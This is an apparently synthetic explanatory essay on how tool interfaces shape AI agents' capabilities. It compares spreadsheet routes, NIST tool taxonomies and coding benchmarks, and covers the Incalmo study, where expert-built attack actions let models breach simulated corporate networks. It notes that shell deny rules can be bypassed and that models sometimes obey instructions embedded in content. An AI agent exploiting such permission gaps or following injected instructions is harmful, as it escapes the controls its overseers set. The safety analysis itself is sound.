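# Tool interface design as a control point for dangerous capabilities of AI agents

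## What an agent's interface consists of

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an AI agent when a developer runs it in a loop, in which it requests actions and receives the results until the task ends. An agent can act only through tools, which are functions the model can call to observe or change something outside its own text. Examples are a search engine, a calendar, a spreadsheet program, and a shell, which runs any command on a computer. Because every action goes through a tool, the choice of tools is a possible control point, a place in the system where someone can set a limit that holds.

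The choice of tools matters because the same model can be harmless with one set and dangerous with another. A model that knows a lot about computer security can do little harm if it can only read a calendar, but it could use that knowledge to do much more damage if it is connected to a shell on a company network. The difference is easier to explain starting with a low-risk task.

### One request, three routes

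Suppose a user asks an agent to raise every price in column C of a spreadsheet by five per cent. The software around the model, called the harness (or scaffold, in many papers), sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its arguments must take. The model replies with a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, the model never runs anything and never receives the code behind a tool, only the description and the result.

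The harness then checks the request against its rules, runs or refuses it, and adds the outcome to the conversation as an observation. Based on that observation, the model either requests another call or writes a final answer, which ends the loop.

The form of the requests depends on which tools are on the list. With mouse and keyboard control, each request is one small action. The toolset in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking at a pair of pixel coordinates, typing text and pressing a key. To change the column, the model can request a screenshot, locate column C, click the first price, type the new one, press Return, and continue this way to the bottom of the sheet. It can also do this with fewer actions by entering a formula in a spare column, filling it down and pasting the results back. The harness can answer a click with just "OK" and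 has to return an image only for a screenshot or a zoomed-in view, so the model often cannot tell whether a click hit the right cell until it requests another image.

With a shell, one command can run a short script that opens the file, multiplies the column and saves the result. The observation is whatever text the script prints, which may be nothing.

The remaining route is to call a purpose-built tool. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary desktop software, offers 158 such tools alongside 11 basic mouse and keyboard operations. One tool returns all the data in a spreadsheet column and another sets the values of a column. With these, the price rise takes two calls, and the model does the arithmetic in between. Jia and colleagues count at least four steps to install an extension in a code editor by mouse, and one by tool call.

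All three routes can end in the same saved file, so the *OpenComputer* benchmark (2026) can compare interfaces by checking only the application's final state. On 343 tasks in 14 applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 622 seconds per task with mouse and keyboard and 141 seconds with shell commands and scripts. It was somewhat less successful with the latter.

### A definition

Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, give a definition that fits all three routes. An interface is a triple, *I* = ⟨*c*, *A*, *O*⟩. Here *c* is the part of the computer that the interface connects to, *A* is the set of requests an agent can make through it, and *O* is the set of observations that can come back. Let the computer be in some state *s*, which covers its files, running programs, displays, services and the network addresses it can contact. A request *a* then leads to a new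 state *s′* and an observation *o*:

(*s′*, *o*) ~ *T*(· | *s*, *a*)

The tilde means the result is drawn from a probability distribution. For example, the same click can land on a different button if a window has moved.

For the mouse route, *c* is the desktop, *A* holds clicks and keystrokes, and *O* holds screenshots. For the shell, *c* is everything on the machine that the user account can access, *A* holds commands, and *O* holds text. For the purpose-built call, *c* is only one open workbook, *A* holds a column and a list of values, and *O* holds a confirmation or the changed cells.

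The definition separates the interface from the model, *M*, which generates the requests, and from the harness, *H*, which calls the model, executes its requests, keeps the task within budget and enforces permissions. The agent is the pair (*M*, *H*). Most agents have several interfaces at once, so at each step the model picks both an interface and a request. Anthropic's introductory example, for instance, gives the model a shell and a text editor as well as the mouse. People often say "the interface" when they mean the whole collection. Agashe and colleagues study agents that build their own interfaces, so they need this separation to hold the model and the harness fixed while the interfaces change.

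Other writers define these boundaries differently. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agent research, count tool descriptions as part of the harness, along with memory, credentials and retry logic. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, use "agent interface" only for software layers designed for machines, with structured inputs and deterministic execution. That would exclude the mouse, which seems a mistake for questions of safety because an agent can also delete things by clicking. The broader definition is more useful here, and it also lets one ask what happens when the tools change without a matching change in the rules about them.

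### Abstraction level, reach and permission

Someone who says that an agent has "limited tools" may mean any of three things, and they come apart easily.

Abstraction level is how much work one call does, from a single keystroke to a whole task that the tool carries out by itself. An interface's action primitive is the smallest action it lets an agent request, such as a click, a shell command or an "update column" call. *AnyAct* (2026), a system for choosing among large numbers of tools, includes a catalogue that grades 122 tools for desktop applications by abstraction level. It lists 45 as atomic (setting the contents of a cell), 69 as compound (filling every blank cell from the cell above) and 8 as workflows (calculating year-over-year changes in asset values). Wang and colleagues point out that overly coarse calls limit flexibility and overly fine ones add planning work. A shell is hard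 to place on this scale because the model sets the level with each command, which can list a folder or start a thousand-line program.

Reach is everything an agent can do by combining the calls it has, so it depends on the full set of tools. For example, the column-setting tool in OSWorld-MCP cannot write formulas, so an agent with only that tool could not add one to a spreadsheet. But agents in that benchmark can also type formulas with a keyboard, so the tool's restriction does not reduce their reach.

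Permissions are rules, enforced outside the model, about which calls, targets or effects the agent may use. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program enforces these rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do, but not what the program allows. A rule can deny a call, require the user's approval, or allow it, and the program checks for denials first. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's list of tools, while a rule that denies one shell command leaves the shell on the list and blocks matching requests as they arrive.

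Each of the three can change while the other two stay put:

- The abstraction level changes alone in *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent with nine tools, one of which runs code. In theory the agent could do any task with that tool alone, by writing scripts that reproduce the other eight. Its designers describe the eight as shortcuts that spare the model effort. Take them away and every job becomes more laborious, but no job becomes impossible.
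- Reach changes alone when a developer gives the spreadsheet agent a further call of similar size, one that sends an e-mail, and leaves the existing rules as they are. No single call does more work than before. The agent can now send the price list to a competitor.
- Permission changes alone when someone adds a rule that does not bite. Anthropic warns that a rule against a shell command does not match the same program when the agent starts it in a different form, and that a rule of this kind is no security boundary around the program. Likewise, a restriction on the web-reading tool does not cut off the internet if the agent also has a shell. There is one more rule on the books, and the agent can still do what it could do before.

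In the e-mail case, reading the prices and sending e-mail may each be fine, so a harness that checks each call separately will pass both. Zhu and Cai call this a composition problem, in which individually permissible calls can together produce an impermissible outcome.

Abstraction level is the property most easily mistaken for the others. A high-level call such as "rebuild the quarterly report" is often safer than keystroke access, even though it looks more powerful. The call does a great deal, but it always does the same thing, and an engineer can read its code in advance. An agent that can send keystrokes can do anything a person at the keyboard could do, given a long enough sequence, even though each keystroke does almost nothing.

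### Two taxonomies from NIST

Official vocabulary for describing agents' tools is recent. In January 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held a workshop with about 140 experts, who suggested seven ways to classify tools, including by risk, reliability and ease of monitoring. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, released that August, develops two of the seven in detail.

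One taxonomy sorts tools by function. Perception tools bring in information from databases, web searches or screens. Reasoning tools help the model plan, calculate or remember. Action tools change something, and NIST divides them into logging in, operating a computer, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical equipment, contact with people, and contact with other agents. Of the three spreadsheet routes, mouse control counts as operating a computer, the shell counts as running code, and the column call is best classed as a software extension. The screenshot that goes with mouse control is perception, so a single toolset can belong to two groups.

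The other taxonomy sorts tools by access, based on whether they can only read, can write within constraints, or can write freely, and whether they work in a trusted or untrusted environment. The grid below gives NIST's example systems, with a spreadsheet case added to each.

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted environment** | Retrieval from a document store. *Spreadsheet: a call that returns column C of the company's own workbook* | Use of one application through its screen or its programming interface. *Spreadsheet: the "update column" call on that workbook* | A coding agent in a trusted repository. *Spreadsheet: a shell on a machine that holds only the company's files* |
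| **Untrusted environment** | "Deep research" on the open web. *Spreadsheet: reading a workbook that a stranger sent* | Browser use. *Spreadsheet: updating a column in the stranger's workbook* | Computer use. *Spreadsheet: mouse and keyboard control of a whole desktop with internet access* |

Mouse control appears in the far corner only because, in this example, it covers the whole desktop. If it were confined to the spreadsheet window, it would move to the middle column, beside the purpose-built call. The rows matter because text in a stranger's workbook can contain instructions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

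NIST also notes two ways to move from the right-hand column to the middle one. A developer can supply a tool with restricted operations or constrain a practically unlimited tool, such as code execution. The first approach changes the interface, and the second changes the permissions. Neither taxonomy records abstraction level. The access grid comes closer to measuring reach, but it will mislead anyone who classifies each tool separately without considering that the agent can combine them.

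### From spreadsheets to dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if used, such as the ability to carry out an entire network intrusion without human help. Measuring this ability on a real company's network would be irresponsible, so evaluators use stand-ins.

The simpler stand-in is the capture-the-flag exercise, which began as a competition format for human security specialists. The organisers plant a weakness in a program, a website or an encrypted file and hide a secret string, the flag, behind it. Producing the flag shows that a contestant exploited the weakness, and a computer can check the answer. Most such exercises test one skill on one target. A cyber range is larger. It simulates a network of several machines, with accounts, services and sometimes active defenders, for attack and defence exercises. An agent on a range may have to move from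 one machine to the next, keep track of collected passwords, and recover from dead ends to reach the goal.

Both kinds of test need an interface, and as with the spreadsheet, the evaluator can give the agent a desktop, a shell, or ready-made calls such as "scan the network". A score therefore describes the model together with its tools. Zhu and Cai point out that, in general, changing the available commands can alter results even if the model's weights stay the same.

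Whether limiting the interface limits the danger, and for how long, depends on which of the three properties is restricted. If an agent fails because its reach is too small, a more capable model does not help much unless it finds a flaw in whatever enforces the boundary. If the agent fails only because each call does little and the task needs hundreds of calls in the right order, the protection lasts until models become good at long sequences.

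That second kind of protection already looks weak on harmless work. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared screen control with direct programming calls on tasks from four competitions, keeping the model, the inputs and the underlying software operations the same. The scores were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and screen control scored higher in two of the four competitions. The paper also cites earlier work in which the advantage of programming calls shrank from one generation of Claude models to the next. Breaking into a network is a different sort of task from operating an application, and good tools may remain an advantage there for longer.

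## Why the same model does better or worse with different tools

Good tools can help a model even when they add nothing to its reach. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a strong model at the time, on 300 faults from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python software. The agent has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The model fixed 33 faults with an ordinary Linux shell, and 54 when the shell also had a few extra commands for searching, viewing and editing files. These commands raised the abstraction level but not the reach, because a patient user could get the same effects by typing ordinary shell commands.

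Yang and colleagues redesigned the commands a model can give and the form in which results come back, and they introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for this layer. They argued that a language model is a new kind of user. A person can skip irrelevant text, but a model has to process all of it, and many shell commands have dozens of options. The 10.7-point gain they advertised is slightly inflated because it compares an agent whose prompt included a worked demonstration with a shell agent that had none. The gain is about 7 points when both agents have the demonstration and 9 when neither does.

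The 2024 scores are out of date. According to Rathod (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a different selection of tasks from the same benchmark. But the 2024 experiments also changed one part of the interface at a time, which helps to separate the reasons why tools matter.

### Fewer steps at which to fail

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the whole task, then the chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. If a tool does the work of ten steps in one call, the task shrinks to 5 steps and succeeds about 90% of the time.

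Now suppose the agent notices every failure and retries once. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which has probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Fifty such steps all succeed about 98% of the time.

| Each step succeeds | After a failure | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | The task is lost | 90% | 36% |
| 98% | The agent recovers 57% of the time | 96% | 65% |
| 98% | The agent retries once, with a 98% chance | 99.8% | 98% |
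| 99.9% | The task is lost | 99.5% | 95% |

The third row assumes that the agent notices the failure, that the failure changes nothing, and that the second try is as likely to work as the first. The comparison between columns also assumes that one big call is as reliable as one small one. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that an attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once the first try had failed, probably because failures cluster on the hard edits. The second row uses that 57.2% recovery rate, which lowers the success rate on the 50-step task to 65%.

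Still, the table shows that combining many steps into one tool helps most when a model doesn't correct its own mistakes. Cutting a job from 50 steps to 5 raises the chance of success by 54 percentage points for a model that never recovers from a mistake, but by less than 2 points for one that catches and repairs nearly all of them. A safety limit that works only by making a job longer is therefore weakest against models that check their own work. It works better where mistakes are hard to undo, for example when a wrong password locks an account or a clumsy scan alerts a defender.

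### Expert knowledge built into the tool

A large call can also include decisions that the model would otherwise have to make. One agent had to colour a world map by GDP, in bands of equal width. In an older release of QGIS, a mapping program, it had to work out eleven bands and assemble them through a long chain of poorly documented calls. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens (word fragments that the model reads). In a newer release, which has an operation that produces all the bands from a given width, the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

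In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) tested how well AI models used different releases of the same desktop software. They chose six applications, with four releases of each, and wrote or collected 255 tasks that each produce a file a script can check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash did the tasks through each application's programming interface. In each comparison, the model, harness, tasks and time limits stayed the same, and only the installed release changed. Wu and colleagues excluded any task whose result an older release could not produce, so differences in performance should come mostly from the interface and not from missing features.

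In all 12 pairings of model and application, the model solved more tasks with the application's newest release than with its oldest. In QGIS, Haiku's success rate rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek's from 41% to 69%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. In Impress, a slide editor, the gains were 18 or 19 percentage points. The developers had not designed these releases specifically for AI agents, so ordinary improvements to software can help agents too.

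Fewer steps cannot explain all of the improvement. Haiku's successful QGIS runs fell from an average of 30.4 operations to 21.2, while it spent as many turns as before exploring the interface. DeepSeek improved almost as much without using fewer operations, but its exploration fell by about 31%. The newer release has fuller descriptions of its functions, which may explain DeepSeek's improvement. However, these counts cover only tasks that a model solved in all four releases, so they exclude the tasks that it failed with an earlier release and solved with the newer one.

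Wu and colleagues then generated their own tools and expanded the benchmark to 368 tasks in eight applications. Small commands, each making or reading one change, raised DeepSeek's success rate from 68.5% to 72.3% and cut its token use by 73%. Success rose to 74.5% when theyTook ten sequences of commands that recurred in at least three requests and packaged each as a single command, such as one that lays out a printed map with its legend, scale bar and title. In a stricter test on 110 tasks not used to build the packages, the number of successes rose only from 64 to 67.

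So packaging alone helped modestly here, perhaps because packaging a sequence that the model already performs adds little to what it knows. A package written by an expert can add knowledge that the model lacks. Incalmo, a layer of high-level attack actions for simulated networks, relies on such expert knowledge.

### Shorter and clearer observations

The output a tool returns to the model matters as much as the requests it accepts. The file viewer in SWE-agent displays 100 lines at a time, and with this setting the agent solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks. When Yang and colleagues cut the display to 30 lines, the success rate was 14.3%, and when they displayed the whole file, it was 12.7%. SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five tool outputs to one line each. Keeping the full history lowered the success rate by 3 percentage points.

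The editor produced the largest effect. In a plain shell, a command that changes a file usually prints nothing, so the model gets no confirmation that the change was made as intended. SWE-agent's editor prints the changed lines. It also runs a syntax checker, discards any edit that fails, and returns the error to the model. About half of all runs on the full benchmark contained at least one failed edit. Without the checker, success fell to 15.0%, and without the editor it fell to 10.3%.

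The retry calculation assumes that the agent notices when an attempt has failed, and feedback of this kind helps it do so. Wu and colleagues measured the value of this feedback by telling DeepSeek not to use commands that only read the state of a file, though it could still make every change. Its overall success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. The rate fell by 30 points on spreadsheets but did not change for three of the eight applications. In one task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. It rotated the chair by 180 degrees without checking the starting position, received a message that the command had succeeded, and left the chair facing the wrong way.

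An agent that can inspect its work may still miss its mistakes. Wu and colleagues examined 581 runs in which the agent reported success but the saved file was wrong. The agent had run some check in 569 of them, and in 416 of those it had read the file back independently.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, describe the general problem as a gap between what a model intends and what the harness executes. For example, a model may try to replace one occurrence of a phrase while the harness replaces them all, or the harness may cut off a long output just before the line that reports a failed test. Their harness rejects an edit that matches more than one place, and it cuts the middle out of long outputs because the beginning and end are more likely to contain the important lines.

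### Less choice among actions

Adding a tool can lower a model's performance. Yang and colleagues tried a search tool that steps through matches one at a time, as text editors do. The model tended to go through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. It solved 12.0% of tasks with this tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. It solved 18.0% with a tool that lists all matches briefly and prompts the model to narrow its query if there are more than 50.

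This evidence supports simple commands more than short lists of commands. QGIS's main toolbox grew from 272 operations to 440 over the releases that Wu and colleagues tested, and agents got better at using it. The researchers' own generated interfaces can contain thousands of commands. These interfaces group commands by the object each one changes and show short summaries first, so the model reads the full description of only a few. The number of options a model has to consider at one time probably matters more than the total.

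Giving models more text about their options does not replace this arrangement. When Wu and colleagues supplied the official manuals and required four models to consult them when unsure, one model gained 1.4 points and the other three lost between 1.1 and 1.9.

Cutting the list of commands too far leaves the agent unable to do some tasks, and this effect is much larger than any described above. With CLI-Anything, an existing system that generates commands for an application, DeepSeek's success rate was 17.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute 98.7% of the failures to commands that did not exist. Their own tools had a milder form of the same fault. On FreeCAD, an engineering design program, DeepSeek succeeded on 77.4% of tasks with the generated commands and 96.8% with the original programming interface, partly because the automatic process had not produced some of the commands the tasks needed.

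### Familiarity from training

Two tools can do the same thing and still suit different models. According to Gupta and colleagues, GPT models work best when they change code with a particular patch command and format. Grok-4.20 does poorly with a single tool for both viewing and editing files, and better with separate tools. Most models benefit from seeing line numbers, but Grok has trouble telling the numbers from the text, so the harness leaves them out. Gupta and colleagues regard such differences as by-products of training and advise developers to adapt to them.

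Comparisons between tools are harder to interpret when a model has had more practice with some tools than with others. If a model scores badly with a new interface, the interface may be bad, or the model may have had no practice with it. In the second case, a developer could fix the problem by training the model on the interface, without improving the interface.

### Six tool designs with similar abilities

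Most of the experiments so far changed several things at once. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the agent's abilities the same and vary only how the tools presented them. They tested each combination of 65 software faults, three models and six interface designs ten times, for 11,700 runs in total.

The researchers' baseline was a shell alone. A "structured" design added simple commands for searching the code, viewing part of a file, replacing a piece of text and creating a file. Another added a search tool that accepted plain English and passed the request to a second copy of the same model, which searched with shell commands. A fourth design replaced the shell with Python, so that each request was a short program. The remaining two added a notepad and a list of hypotheses, which only stored text. To check that Python had not extended the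 agents' abilities, the researchers inspected 100 Python requests and matched 97 to things that agents with a shell already do.

Average success was similar across the designs, but consistency differed. Xu and colleagues estimated the chance that several attempts at the same task would all succeed, which can vary a great deal even when the average is the same. For example, an agent that solves every task half the time has about a 0.2% chance of solving a given task nine times in a row. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average, but it will succeed all nine times on half the tasks.

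The structured commands were the only addition that improved this measure for all three models. The table compares them with the shell alone.

| Model | Tool-use errors per run, shell alone | Chance that nine attempts all succeed, shell alone → structured | Change in steps | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 3.11 | 2.0% → 9.4% | −33% | −32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.35 | 26.6% → 28.0% | +5% | +20% |
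| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.54 | 25.2% → 28.3% | +8% | +20% |

Qwen, the weakest of the three models, improved most because it had been making the most errors. With the structured commands, its broken edits fell from 1.64 to 0.19 per run, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. But requests for the wrong file or folder rose from 0.52 to 0.97. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the stricter tools report mistakes that a shell silently lets through.

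With the simple commands, the two stronger models became only slightly more consistent and needed more steps. They already fit about 1.4 to 1.5 basic operations into each shell command, compared with Qwen's 1.15, so the simple commands spread that work over more turns. Each extra turn adds many input tokens because the harness resends the whole history to the model.

Python, by contrast, cut the number of steps by 28% to 40%, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives 41.6%, which is best read as an upper figure. Consistency stayed level or fell, though it should have risen if only step count mattered. Qwen's chance of nine successes in a row dropped from 2.0% to 0.2%. This is plausibly because a whole program has more places to go wrong than a single command, which makes big steps less reliable than small ones. An expert's ready-made tool avoids this problem because someone has already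 written and tested the program inside it.

Agents using the English-language search found more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones, and their final repairs were much the same. The notepad and the hypothesis list made little difference. Models mostly used them to write down what they would have written anyway.

The two experiments differ too much in tasks and tools to show that interface design has stopped mattering to average success since SWE-agent. But the results across the three models are consistent with the idea that better tools mainly help with errors that stronger models seldom make.

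### An early comparison on security tasks

All of this evidence comes from harmless work. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison for security in *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. The fastest human teams had taken between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues ran two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in four harnesses, with 15 steps per attempt and three attempts per task. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

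In the standard harness, the model wrote down its reflections and a plan before each shell command, and each command finished before the next began. A second harness dropped the written reasoning, and a third added web search. The fourth gave the model a terminal that stayed open between requests. The model sent keystrokes to the terminal as a person would, so it could exchange messages with another machine or interrupt a program that ran too long.

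Both models solved 7 tasks in the standard harness. With the open terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8 and GPT-4o solved 4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a richer set of actions lets a model do more but also gives it more chances to make mistakes. Their records support this for GPT-4o, which often left off the newline that makes a terminal run a command. In one attempt, it took eight more steps, over half the number allowed, to notice the missing newline, and then it made the same mistake again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the newline consistently, and in one case it stopped a slow scan and started a narrower one.

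The counts are very weak evidence. A change from 7 to 8 is a difference of one task. A change from 7 to 4 could also be chance. Suppose the four were all among the original seven, so that exactly three tasks changed, all for the worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Extra attempts had a similar effect with no change of tools. GPT-4o solved 5 tasks in a separate run with one attempt each, and 7 with three attempts. The comparison supports the weak conclusion that a richer terminal does not help every model, and the missing newlines are better evidence for it than the scores.

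*CT0* (2026), a paper on a small model for cybersecurity, finds that the best systems' scores on 33 of the Cybench tasks have since risen from under 20% to above 80% in two years. GPT-5.5 solved 27 of the 33, again with three attempts per task, but with up to 300 steps in each, so part of the rise since 2024 may reflect a higher step limit. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the tasks it ran, in every one of ten attempts, and judged Cybench no longer informative enough about the strongest models. A better terminal cannot raise a perfect score, so any advantage from tools can only appear on harder tasks.

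## High-level attack actions in simulated networks

The agents in Cybench typed commands or keystrokes. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, replaced the model's command line with five high-level actions. Claude Sonnet 4 captured data or key machines in 37 of 40 simulated networks with these actions, and in 3 with a shell. This is the most direct public evidence that abstraction level can change a dangerous capability.

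The researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University, except Keane Lucas, who was at Anthropic. They wanted to automate the work of red teams, specialists who attack a company's network with its permission to find weak points before real attackers do. A red team usually has to work through other machines to reach the one it wants. It enters through an exposed machine, searches it for passwords and other leads, and uses them to get into the next one.

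### A planner with five tasks

In Incalmo, a language model chooses each step of a network attack, and task agents carry it out. The model specifies a target and one of five tasks: scan a network, move onto another machine, gain higher privileges on a machine, search a machine for information, or copy data out. The task agent then works out the commands. To move onto a database server, for instance, it looks up the known ways in, picks one that fits and uses it.

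The model can also query Incalmo's record of the machines, services and passwords found so far, and Incalmo can list possible routes from these to a given target. The model therefore doesn't have to search through the raw output of earlier commands.

In the first version of the study, the model wrote its requests as short Python functions, so it could combine several tasks or questions in one request. If a function contained an error, Incalmo returned the error message and the model could try again. The description of the available calls was 147 lines long.

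In one run from that version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked a copy of the network that was breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. It needed only six tasks to steal the contents of the first database. It scanned the outer network, moved onto a web server, searched it and found passwords, moved onto a database server, searched that, and copied the data out. It then worked through the other 47 databases in the same way.

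### Forty networks, five attempts each

To test Incalmo, Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 cyber ranges with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand. The Equifax network has two web servers with the same weakness as in the real breach, a file of passwords on one of them, and 48 databases on a second network. Another range draws on the Colonial Pipeline attack, and the goal is to gain control of 15 devices that operate physical equipment. Others are more abstract, such as the "chain" networks, where each of 25 machines holds the password to another.

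Each agent had five attempts per network and 75 minutes per attempt. The researchers used three measures:

- **Success** means that the agent captured at least one critical asset, such as the data in one of the 48 databases, in at least one attempt.
- **Total acquisition** is the share of all critical assets that the agent captured across its attempts.
- **Reliability** is the likelihood that any single attempt captures at least one asset.

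The counts of 37 and 3 use the most lenient measure of success, under which one success in five attempts is enough. An agent with only a 20% chance per attempt would still succeed on a network about 67% of the time. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but less so for one who gets caught after the first failure.

On the ten hand-built networks, Singer and colleagues tested three existing kinds of autonomous agent and PentestGPT, which recommends commands for a person to type. The strongest of these alternatives was the shell agent, a plain shell with a prompt they wrote with an expert at a leading AI company. With Sonnet 4, it took data from only one of the Equifax databases and part of the data in one chain network. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took some data in the chain network and nothing elsewhere.

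On total acquisition, Incalmo beat the shell agent in 37 networks and tied in 3. The ties must be the three networks where Incalmo captured nothing, so it also captured more than the shell agent in each of the three networks where the shell agent had some success. Incalmo therefore succeeded in 34 networks where the shell agent failed, and there were no networks where only the shell agent succeeded. Some of the networks are variants of one another, so these are not 34 independent results, but chance is not a serious explanation for the difference, whereas it was for the handful of tasks that separated the harnesses in Cybench.

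The successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model fees.

### The earlier version with ten networks

Many accounts of Incalmo, including Anthropic's summary, describe the first version of the study, from early 2025. It tested six models that are now old, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on ten networks. With Incalmo, the models captured every critical asset in five networks and some in four more. When they used a shell instead, the only success was a single file that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took from a chain network.

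The later result of 37 out of 40 networks is considerably stronger than the nine out of ten in the first version, although the proportions are similar. The later result comes from one model with five attempts at each network. In the first version, a network counted as a success if any of the six models succeeded in any of five attempts, which allowed up to 30 attempts per network.

Complete success was also unreliable in the first version. Only one model captured everything in all five attempts, and it did so on only one network. Models often reached one goal and stopped, although they could have queried Incalmo for remaining routes. All six models failed on one network, which required a scan from outside and another from inside. The best models never ran the second scan because they pursued other targets instead.

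### Why the shell agents failed

For the first version, the researchers compared the commands that the shell agents had issued on two networks with a working solution. Depending on the model and the network, between 28% and 81% of the commands had nothing to do with the solution. For example, the agents guessed passwords where guessing could not work or attacked services with no weakness. Another 9% to 32% had a sensible aim but contained mistakes. Of the 235 commands that were both relevant and correct, 229 only listed the machines on a network.

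Some mistakes were hard for an agent to notice. A scan with the wrong settings reports that the machines have no weaknesses instead of returning an error. This looks like a valid answer, so the agent tries something else.

The later version also reports that the agents used fragile methods to keep control of machines they had already entered, and that output from old commands filled their context windows.

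Incalmo addresses each of these problems. Its task agents run commands that an expert has already worked out, its information services direct the model to routes that might work, and a separate service maintains access to compromised machines. The researchers removed these parts one at a time to find out which mattered.

### Removing parts of the toolkit

| What the model could request | Who worked out the commands | Networks where it captured something |
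|---|---|---|
| Any shell command | The model | 3 of 40 (Sonnet 4) |
| Five tasks, plus questions | Expert-built task agents | 37 of 40 (Sonnet 4) |
| 19 low-level actions, plus questions | The model chose and ordered the actions | 0 of 10 (any of ten models) |
| Five tasks, without questions | Expert-built task agents | One to five fewer than with questions, depending on the model |
| Five tasks, plus questions | Language models in place of all the task agents | 0 of 3 |

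The third row is the most informative. Singer and colleagues replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or attacking one particular kind of web server. These mirror the actions that the task agents combine, so the model could still do roughly the same things as with the full toolkit. It also kept the information services. But the tools no longer supplied the knowledge of which small actions to combine, in what order and with what settings, and without that no model captured anything on any of the ten networks. Six models had failed in the same way in the first version of the study.

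This result also shows that ready-made attack code alone doesn't explain why Incalmo did better than the shell agents, which had to find or write their own. The models with 19 actions had ready-made attack code too, and it didn't help them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with the 19 actions than with a shell, since it took no files from the chain network, where it had taken one with the shell.

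Removing the information services reduced the models' success less than removing the five tasks, which no model could do without. The task agents could still consult the services, but the model could not. GPT-4o mini, for example, captured something on only two networks without them. The services therefore helped the models plan, but some models could manage without them on some networks.

Model size mattered less than the interface. In the first version, small models with Incalmo outperformed large models with a shell on nine of the ten networks. In the chain network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller of the two Anthropic models, took all 25 files with Incalmo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet took one with a shell.

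In the last row, a language model did each task agent's job as well as the planning. The planning model could still choose from the same five tasks, but without the expertise built into the task agents, the attack succeeded on none of the three networks. Three networks are too few to establish much, but the result agrees with the 19-action test in suggesting that high-level actions don't help an attacker unless they are carried out reliably.

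### A narrow interface can be more dangerous than a broad one

Giving an agent fewer tools does not necessarily make it safer. *The Brain Behind Next-Generation Cyber Attacks*, by the security company Check Point, accurately describes Incalmo as constraining the model to a defined set of attack actions. In most software, such a constraint would count as a safety feature.

An agent with a shell could in principle do everything that an agent with Incalmo can, and much more, because every Incalmo task is ultimately carried out through ordinary commands. Some sequences of shell commands would empty all 48 databases, but the model has to find one within 75 minutes, and Sonnet 4 almost never did. Incalmo removes nearly all the sequences that don't work and provides the ones that do as five named tasks.

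Reach therefore limits the harm an agent can do, and how close a given model comes to that limit depends on the interface's abstraction level. A model far below the limit can become more dangerous when given an interface with less reach but higher-level actions.

A reviewer can infer very little about an interface's danger from the number of calls it offers. In the first version of the study, models captured something on one network with a shell, on none with 19 actions and on nine with five tasks, so danger did not rise or fall steadily as the number of calls decreased. A reviewer using NIST's access grid could easily go wrong. The grid would rank Incalmo as safer than a shell, because Incalmo's five fixed operations look like constrained write access and a shell is unconstrained.

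Some high-level calls are still safer than keystroke access. The spreadsheet agent's "update column" call is safer because its code can change only one column. An engineer can also predict what "move onto another machine" will do by reading its code, but that call breaks into another machine. A call's safety depends on the worst effect it can have, which a short list of call names does not reveal.

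The argument also depends on the model's skill, since packaged expertise helps most when a model lacks it. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the data from the Equifax network with only a shell. For a model that can already do what the five tasks do, the shell may be the more dangerous interface, because it also allows everything that Incalmo's designers left out.

### How much of the ability is in the tool?

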